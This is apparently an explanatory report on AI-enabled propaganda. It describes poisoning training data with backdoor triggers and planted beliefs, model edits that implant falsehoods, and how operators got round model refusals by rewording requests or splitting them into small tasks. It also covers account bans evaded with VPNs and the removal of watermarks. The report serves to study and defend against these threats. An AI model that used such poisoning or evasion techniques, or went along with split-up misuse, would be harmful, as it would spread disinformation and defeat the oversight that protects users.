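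Training on documents worked less well when a claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. It worked best for plausible claims about recent events, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Much political disinformation consists of such claims, so a developer or government with full control of a model could probably implant it quite deeply. But Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, not values or whole ideologies. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests edits to moral judgements, but mainly in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

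### How much planted text is enough?

Data poisoning does not require access to the model, only to text that it will train on. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens:

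- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 doctored tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more doctored documents. Those documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, so the experiment does not show that 250 web pages could change a chatbot's politics.

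A made-up trigger phrase has no other meaning in the training text, so no other documents contradict the doctored ones. A false claim about a well-known politician has to compete with thousands of other documents, and it is useful to a propagandist only if it appears in answers to ordinary questions. Even trigger effects can fade. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

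Experiments on beliefs need no trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that planted text made models favour one product or one factual answer over another, whoever was asking. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated whether such text could get into training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl without posting anything:

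- 3.4% of pages had comments
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the quality filters
- 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = about 0.13% of all pages

This is a small share, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a comparable open collection. The estimate relies on one developer's filters, and it may be too high because many sites have bot defences that the researchers could not see.

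Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how much more often a poisoned model preferred the promoted company than an unpoisoned one did. The table gives the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

| Planted share of training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
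|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Post-training removed most of the effect, although it wasn't designed to. Even the lowest rate meant about 520,000 planted tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments, far more than 250. As with the gibberish attack, the absolute amount of planted text may matter more than the percentage. At the 0.001% rate, the effect before post-training was only 3.0 points in the smallest model, which had seen a twentieth as much planted text.

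In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on either the false posts, corrected versions or unrelated text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 after the corrected ones and 1 after the unrelated text.

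Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. In a follow-up experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, still led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the number 183 but used the correct legal wording led to no such claims. The model had learned the story from the wording, more or less independently of the number.

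The posts made up 1.76% of the training text in this experiment, over a thousand times the lowest rate in Graf's. The experiment is therefore more like a company training a model on a poorly chosen archive than an outsider planting comments on the web. An outsider could still plausibly change what a commercial model says about politics by poisoning its training text, and the most likely targets are again obscure subjects and languages with little text online.

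### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Elon Musk considers Wikipedia too liberal and calls it "Wokepedia". He said his programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026).

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of the 885,279 launch articles with Wikipedia. Slightly more than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these stayed very close to the originals. Some of the others also contained copied passages without the notice. An entry on an Indian power station even reproduced Wikipedia's slip "Commissioned on 1996". The two encyclopedias differed more in their sources:

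| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

These labels come from Wikipedia's own editors, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a sister organisation. However, independent ratings of the websites showed the same pattern. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. But 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic sources, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

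*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four models rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world for bias. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, usually in the politician's favour, and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher on social liberals, whom Wikipedia tended to favour. The models disagreed widely about how much bias there was, with DeepSeek rating 87% of all articles neutral and Claude only 25%. All four still found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though Grok found only slightly more.

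Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. For politicians who had served in Congress, they compared the shift with an ideology score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative):

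shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

- A conservative at +0.5: 0.067 + 0.114 = 0.18 to the right
- A moderate liberal at −0.3: 0.067 − 0.068 = about zero
- A strong liberal at −0.6: 0.067 − 0.136 = 0.07 to the left

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. This conclusion is a little generous to Grokipedia, because the formula also moves a politician in the exact centre to the right. Their classifier cannot distinguish an article that takes a conservative's side from one that describes conservative positions at greater length. They found no sign of extra help for Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent heavily, so nobody seems to have adjusted articles for individual candidates. Musk's stated aims make a deliberate overall slant likely, but Grok's tendency to describe politicians in their supporters' language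 could produce much of the same pattern.

Many of Grokipedia's errors have no political purpose. Adair, a journalism professor and the founder of PolitiFact, found that one article had merged his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. A second article, which was about him, was labeled "fact-checked by Grok" but had 32 mistakes. Wikipedia's article about him had none, though he thought it dwelt on trivia and lacked criticism of his work.

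### Tampering with Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so changing it takes less skill than changing a model. Making a change last is harder, because other editors can see and reverse it. This protection depends on having enough independent editors. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade and gave its history articles a nationalist slant, according to an assessment published in 2021 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. A government can also set up a rival. Triedman and Mantzarlis mention Ruwiki, a state-sanctioned alternative to the Russian edition.

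Language models make it easier to produce edits that look respectable. Princeton researchers ran AI detectors on English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, and the detectors flagged more than 5%, at settings that wrongly flag about 1% of older, human-written articles. Most of the flagged articles probably reflect self-promotion or laziness rather than propaganda, and there is much less evidence about covert campaigns that use models to edit Wikipedia. Links to Pravda sites have been documented in Wikipedia's references, but nobody has shown that the network's operators added them. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Wikipedia blocks AI submissions, while Adair describes its editors as overworked and still debating how to use AI. Gildersleve (2025) warns that AI tools are taking Wikipedia's audience as well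 as its content, which could eventually leave fewer people to notice a false edit.

### From the encyclopedia back to the model

Errors in a reference work can return to models through retrieval or training. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is only 1.4% of Wikipedia's roughly 25 million, but still a lot for a site less than six months old. Training can preserve errors that have since been removed, because developers train on copies of Wikipedia from particular dates, and a copy may contain a false edit that somebody reversed an hour later. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work that demonstrated poisoning through Wikipedia edits.

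The researcher Renée DiResta encountered the beginning of such a loop. Grokipedia's original entry on her claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. This was false, as DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, and the entry's source was a political activist. The claim could spread further like this:

1. The activist publishes the claim.
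2. Grokipedia repeats it and cites the activist.
3. A chatbot repeats it and cites Grokipedia.
4. A blogger quotes the chatbot, and the next model trains on all of these pages.

The claim would then appear to have several sources, although all of them trace back to one person. By DiResta's account, only the first two steps happened in her case. Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but tracing one political falsehood through the whole cycle would require training data records that companies do not publish.

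Corrections have to pass through the same reference work as the errors, and they can be delayed there. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits around 24 April 2026, leaving 13,002 waiting by August. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. For about five months, a person with a false biography had no way to get it corrected, while chatbots could keep citing it.

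### Detecting a changed fact

Doctored copies like PoisonGPT are easy to detect if the original developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its files, because any edit changes the fingerprint. Without the original, an investigator can look for traces of the edit. ROME adds a grid whose rows are all multiples of a single row, like (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the example above. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed. Neither check helps when the developer itself trained the falsehood into the model.

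General benchmarks are a poor test for planted falsehoods. When Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capital cities, its score on 14,042 general-knowledge questions was only 0.31 points lower than that of a model trained the same way on the true capitals, a difference that could be chance. Asking about the fact directly works better but can mislead in both directions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule picked a capital from their answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on the true capitals.

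A damaged model can also look repaired when tested with direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, these models still led to the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among eight cities. Unpoisoned models scored 88.4% after the same retraining. An audit should therefore include tasks that depend on the fact, such as writing a briefing. It should also check the whole story in each answer, because a search for the number 183 would have missed 8 of the 15 false bushfire answers.

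Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues found that probes could identify most implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were mainly about recent events. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models trained further on false facts switch abruptly from the true answer to the false one, so a developer who tests only occasionally may get no early warning.

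It is better to catch planted text before training. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page and compare copies of the page over time to see what outsiders have added. Wikipedia's public edit history lets anyone make such comparisons. DiResta and Robertson had to compare archived copies of about 480 Grokipedia pages to check whether the text had changed, because Grokipedia's own log was not reliable enough. After a mass rewrite in March 2026, the log listed some edits as rejected even though their content was in the articles.

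## What AI companies can detect and what they miss

Outsiders can question a model about a fact they suspect somebody has changed, but only the company that runs the model can read what people ask it to write. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who look for propagandists among their users.

### From a first signal to a ban

A single request seldom identifies a propagandist, since a student might also want a news story translated and a shop might also want 50 short posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts such requests in a "gray zone" and says the company looks for patterns in an account's behaviour instead. Language and working hours can be part of a pattern. One group of ChatGPT users wrote emails as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy, but OpenAI noticed that they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly kept mainland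 office hours.

Classifiers search for signs like these, and investigators then look for matching posts on the open web. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection systems and investigations. It found the other two through tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI about a repeat offender in Kenya. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to investigate "No Bell". Some operators reveal who they are. The Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

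The company then bans the accounts and trains its systems to recognise the same behaviour. It may also pass on "indicators", such as web domains and account names, to other companies, researchers or the authorities. In the LKM case, Anthropic shared an identifier that tied about 70 fake news sites to one account, and others could use that identifier to find the whole network.

An AI company can sometimes act before a campaign has posted anything, when a social network would have nothing to examine. But once the campaign goes live, the company can no longer follow it directly and has to judge its reach from the same public evidence as everyone else.

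### Ways around a ban

OpenAI blocks users in China and Russia, and Anthropic blocks users in Iran, but operators from all three countries got in through VPNs. Bot Mutiny notes that the Russians behind "Dark Clark" used one. Propagandists could also use stolen keys. In one hacking case, criminals used a customer's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks.

Banned operators also come back. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes new accounts working for an operation the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos. A banned operator loses some time and perhaps a carefully built workflow, but can easily open a new account.

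Users can sometimes get around a model's objections by rewording a request. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in a scheme for scoring radio staff, the coordinator in Bangui relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well after the developer split the job into small tasks. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Stricter refusals would stop some of this misuse, but they would mostly affect honest users, who far outnumber propagandists among people asking for translations or website code.

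An operator can also take the work elsewhere, as Chinese police apparently did after ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. If the work moves to an open-weight model on the operator's own computer, there is no account to close. The Malian surveillance platform, for example, runs on a local language model, so banning the consultant who designed it ended Claude's help with the programming but left the platform working.

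Some operators with access to local models still use commercial ones. OpenAI could not tell why Chinese operators had used an American model to criticise American AI. They may have chosen it partly because it writes better English. If so, AI companies will probably see less of this activity as open-weight models improve.

### Why the published cases cannot be counted

A case reaches the public only if the operator uses that company's model, the company notices, and it then decides to publish. None of these steps is a random draw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each run 100 operations and that the companies catch and publish half of those they could see:

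- Country A: 100 operations × 60% using ChatGPT or Claude × 50% = 30 published cases
- Country B: 100 operations × 10% using ChatGPT or Claude × 50% = 5 published cases

Country A would look six times as active as Country B, even though they differ only in Country B's preference for local models. Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks, including hackers and scammers, between February 2024 and October 2025. A larger investigation team would raise that number even if misuse stayed the same.

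The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases cannot reliably show how many actors misuse their models. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching two separate samples and counting the fish that appear in both, but this method requires independent catches. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes caught the same actor, but they also send each other tips, which increases the overlap and would make the estimated total too small.

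### When the company is the target

OpenAI's June 2026 report covered campaigns against the company's own interests. Besides the comments on data centres, it described X accounts that began claiming in late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI calls the claims entirely false. None of the accounts seemed to have posted text from its models, so its logs were of little use. OpenAI linked the accounts to the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign because they amplified that campaign's accounts and because accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours. These links are fair evidence that the two groups coordinated, but weaker evidence of who directed them.

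The report also came at a convenient time, five days after Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) covered the industry's suspicions of Chinese involvement. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that many prominent promoters of this theory had money in AI, while independent researchers had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort. TechSpot points out that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to portray opposition to data centres as a Chinese campaign. It also objects to the report's use of the word "claimed" for the accounts' statements that data centres were raising electricity prices, because prices near them have risen.

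OpenAI claimed less than this criticism might suggest. It rated both campaigns in the lowest category, and Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already". The company's interests show more in its choice of subject and its language about "democratic AI" than in its conclusions.

Companies' interests could also affect what they leave out. None of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported originated in the United States, and a journalist rather than an AI company exposed the American site Acutus. Companies may report fewer domestic operations because fewer exist, because American campaigners look like ordinary customers, or because accusing them is politically awkward. Readers can't tell which from the reports. However, Anthropic did publish several failures of its own safeguards, which it could easily have kept quiet.

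### Rules on political persuasion

A company can only enforce the rules it has, and the main developers agree more about deception than about open campaigning.

| Developer and date of rules | Campaigning | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans political campaigning and lobbying | Bans election interference and impersonation |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allows political writing, but not targeting voters | Bans deceptive political uses and coordinated fake accounts |
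| Google, December 2024 | No specific ban | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that aim to deceive |
| Meta, April 2025 (licence for Llama 4) | No specific ban | Bans disinformation and passing off output as human |

A political party that built an honest, clearly labelled chatbot to argue for its candidate would break OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's. Meta's terms are the hardest to enforce, because anyone can download Llama and run it where Meta cannot monitor its use.

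OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion risk before releasing them. In 2023, its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on testing for serious risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The policy barred the release of any model still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards were added. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as a "medium" persuasion risk, only just above "low".

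In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which now covered only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules, its instructions on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that OpenAI was ignoring context, such as the risk to children and to people in authoritarian states.

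Later research supports both sides to some extent. AI has since out-argued champion debaters, so Etzioni was right about the trend. But most documented operations failed to find an audience, which testing a model's persuasiveness would not have predicted. The change matters most for open-weight models, because account bans and investigations can't reach copies that people run themselves. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 after testing them for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, but persuasion was no longer on the list of dangers to test for.

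### Detectors, watermarks and labels

Without a company's logs, investigators have to work from the text. AI-text detectors estimate from its wording whether a model wrote it. Early detectors were poor, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 after reporting that it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The best detectors are now much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Only Pangram could keep wrongful flags to 0.5% or less and still catch nearly all the AI text. The open-source detector did far worse.

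Several operators tried to hide their use of AI by asking ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers associate with it. A Ghanaian news site published one "No Bell" article in which the missing dashes had left sentences garbled. A more basic limitation is that detecting AI text does not show who wanted it or why, since an honest official with poor English may use the same model as a propagandist.

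A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer adds as the model writes. In a simple version, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and nudges the model towards the "green" half. Ordinary text should be about 50% green. Suppose that watermarked text is 70% green:

- 14 green words out of 20: about 1 in 17 ordinary texts would have at least this many by chance
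- 70 green words out of 100: about 1 in 25,000

Watermarks on AI-generated text are much more reliable in articles than in short comments, which are what many fake accounts post. Google watermarks text from Gemini. OpenAI developed a watermark too, but reported in 2024 that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

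A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Labels suit photographs and videos better than text, because the record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a post. They help honest publishers prove where their work came from, but readers can infer almost nothing about a propagandist's post from a missing label.

### Repeated tests from outside

None of these tools would reveal that a company had quietly changed what its chatbot refuses to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to look for such changes. The researchers regularly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 topics, 20 of which are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be a reaction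 to the subject.

The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced. The system also detected changes that nobody had announced. GPT-5 briefly refused more often on abortion medication, and GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025.

Metaxa and Engler argued in August 2026 for much more testing of this kind. Chatbot answers vary between users, depend on the surrounding software and often disappear afterwards, so nobody can go back later to find out what a model used to answer. Metaxa, who also worked on AI Watchman, and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Suppose that a model refuses a question 20% of the time. If researchers asked it once a week, two successive weeks would give different results by chance in 32% of cases:

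- answer, then refusal: 80% × 20% = 16%
- refusal, then answer: 20% × 80% = 16%

If a model refuses a text about a fifth of the time, researchers who send it 20 times a week would expect about four refusals, and a jump to 12 would be very unlikely without a real change. But sending all 3,121 texts 20 times a week would be expensive, because it would take about 3.2 million requests a year for one model in one language. Metaxa and Engler want companies and foundations to help with the cost. They also want legal protection for researchers, because social media companies have taken legal action against similar work.

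Even frequent tests cannot establish why an answer changed, and tests that only count refusals miss slanted answers. For example, a model could repeat Wikipedia's article on Taiwan perfectly and still give a one-sided answer to an ordinary question about Taiwan. Tests run through a programming interface would miss a rule that applied only to app users in one state during the week before a vote. AI Watchman's test texts are also public, so a company could train its model to handle them well.

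Testing a model from outside doesn't show what other users ask it to do. Open-weight models are easy to test in their published form because their parameters stay the same, but outsiders can't test a copy that a propagandist has altered and keeps on their own computer.

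## What the law covers and what it leaves out

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans propaganda as such. A political party may publish a one-sided leaflet, and a company may generally give its chatbot political opinions. The law usually applies only when something else is wrong, such as a hidden foreign sponsor or a damaging lie about a named person.

| Misuse | Main EU law | Main US law | What escapes |
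|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence operations | Labels on AI text; platforms' duty to manage risks | Registration of foreign agents; ban on foreign election spending | Operators abroad, and many domestic clients |
| Persuasive chatbots | Duty to tell users that they are talking to AI; ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Fraud and election law | Changed opinions without other harm |
| Slanted assistants | Risk assessments by the largest services | Rules for models that federal agencies buy | Most slants chosen by a private owner |
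| Political refusals | The same risk assessments | Almost none | Nearly all refusals |
| Searching for critics | Data protection law | Privacy Act, for federal agencies | Foreign police, and much national security work |
| Planted or altered facts | Sanctions on named outlets; defamation | Defamation | Most false claims about events |

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025 its Article 5 has banned certain manipulative systems, but only if they meet four conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain. Suppose that a company secretly told its chatbot to argue against a new tax, much as Velez and colleagues did with basic income:

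1. Somebody must sell, launch or use an AI system. The company does.
2. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Secret instructions to change users' minds probably qualify.
3. The technique must substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. This is doubtful, since eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point.
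4. The decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The main kinds are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a voter who turns against a tax has probably suffered none of them.

The company would therefore probably escape the ban. Fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines mention harm to society mainly as something that can add to harm to individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* faults the guidelines for giving no concrete examples about elections.

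A lower threshold would cover more political manipulation, but regulators would then have to decide which arguments had distorted voters' judgement. The harm condition keeps them out of most of these disputes, which is a good reason to retain it.

The AI Act's second, less strict category covers "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence how people vote. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will therefore not apply until after France's 2027 presidential election.

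### Labels and the editorial exception

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure, whether or not anyone can prove harm. Developers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Omnibus gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Organisations that use AI professionally must also label deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

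The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count politics among these matters. LKM, the French agency behind about 70 fake news sites, would therefore have to label its articles if it published them today. It could avoid labelling them only if a person had reviewed the text or an editor controlled it, and somebody took editorial responsibility for it.

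The review has to include at least fact-checking, so a quick approval or a grammar check does not count. Readers should also be able to easily find out who is responsible. Acutus, the American site with no named editors and 44-second reviews, would fail both requirements if it published for European readers. A Russian state newsdesk with experienced editors would have a better claim to the exception, and a regulator would have to show that the newsdesk's fact-checking was a sham.

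The duty to label also leaves some people out:

- **Clients.** A company that commissions an advertising agency, and leaves it to decide how to use AI, does not have to label the result. The same reasoning would probably excuse the clients of influence-as-a-service firms, who are often the ones with the political motive.
- **Private individuals.** Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity has no duty to label it.
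- **Chatbot answers.** A news summary that only one user sees does not count as published. That user already knows that a machine wrote it, but a label would not reveal a slant anyway.

The rules for bots are stricter. An AI agent that talks to people must disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. The MEK-aligned group's model, which chatted with an activist's contacts in his style, would clearly break this rule in the EU.

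National authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone can complain to them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower. With invented turnovers:

- Large company: €20 billion × 3% = €600 million
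- Small agency: €2 million × 3% = €60,000

An agency with a rich client might be willing to risk a €60,000 fine. The law also applies to foreigners who aim AI-generated text at the EU, but a French regulator has little chance of collecting a fine in Tehran. Most labels will therefore come from publishers who aren't trying to deceive their readers. The duty to label is still useful because a regulator can act on a missing label without judging whether the article is true.

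### ChatGPT and Grok under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first chatbot to come under the DSA, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is.

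From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Other researchers gain a right to access anything public on ChatGPT's interface. The DSA designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. It is unclear how far the duties extend to answers written without a search, which is important because many slants do not come from web searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be covered as a "related system".

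These duties require OpenAI to look for problems and explain what it has done about them, but they don't specify which political answers are correct. Their effect therefore depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges the explanations. The duties could also cover refusals to answer, since a company must consider freedom of expression, among other things. A company with a smaller chatbot has no such duty, even if the chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre.

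Grok is part of X, which has been under the strictest rules since 2023. The Omnibus has also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built into such platforms. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people from photographs of them, including at least 23,000 images of children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what we can expect for more contested content if regulators cannot enforce the law even in this case. A politically slanted answer is usually legal and much harder to identify, so regulators will probably give it lower priority.

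### Paid politics in the EU

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies its sponsor, with details of the cost and any targeting. Online advertisers may target people only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertising about a vote in the three months before it.

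The EU's political advertising regulation requires the sponsor's name to appear however the agency made the advertisement, so it covers a client whom Article 50 of the AI Act might miss. It is most useful when money passes through a company that keeps records. The regulation exempts unpaid views that people express in a personal capacity, and covert operations try to make their posts look like such views. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed some abuse but also a legitimate way for small parties to reach voters.

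### What the First Amendment rules out

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents governments from restricting most speech, and political speech has the strongest protection. A false statement isn't illegal merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so it does not stop xAI from giving Grok a political line. It may even protect xAI's right to do so. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's words are anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide.

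US states have mostly legislated about deepfakes. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising by June 2026, and the most common requirement was a disclaimer. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, Minnesota goes further by banning unauthorised deepfakes of candidates that are intended to hurt the candidate or influence an election, even if they are labelled. These laws mainly concern images and sound, so they usually don't cover leaflets or conversations generated by a language model.

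Courts have limited such laws in California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody of a campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and the state passed two laws that September. One restricted deceptive election deepfakes and required a label even on parody. The other required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law within weeks, partly because the label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that the first violated the First Amendment and the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

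Mendez accepted that deepfakes could harm elections, but thought the state had to use narrower means. Disclosure rules for political advertisers are more likely to survive a court challenge, because the Supreme Court has long upheld rules that make them identify themselves. California separately requires political committees to label AI-generated advertisements.

### Foreign propaganda and the offices that tracked it

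Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda". But the government can require disclosure of the source. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who do political work in the US for a foreign government or other foreign principal have to register and label their material.

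Prosecutors used this law in September 2024, when they accused two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT of secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The charges concerned unregistered work and hidden payments, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any video was false. The law is much harder to use against someone who stays in Russia and sends no money.

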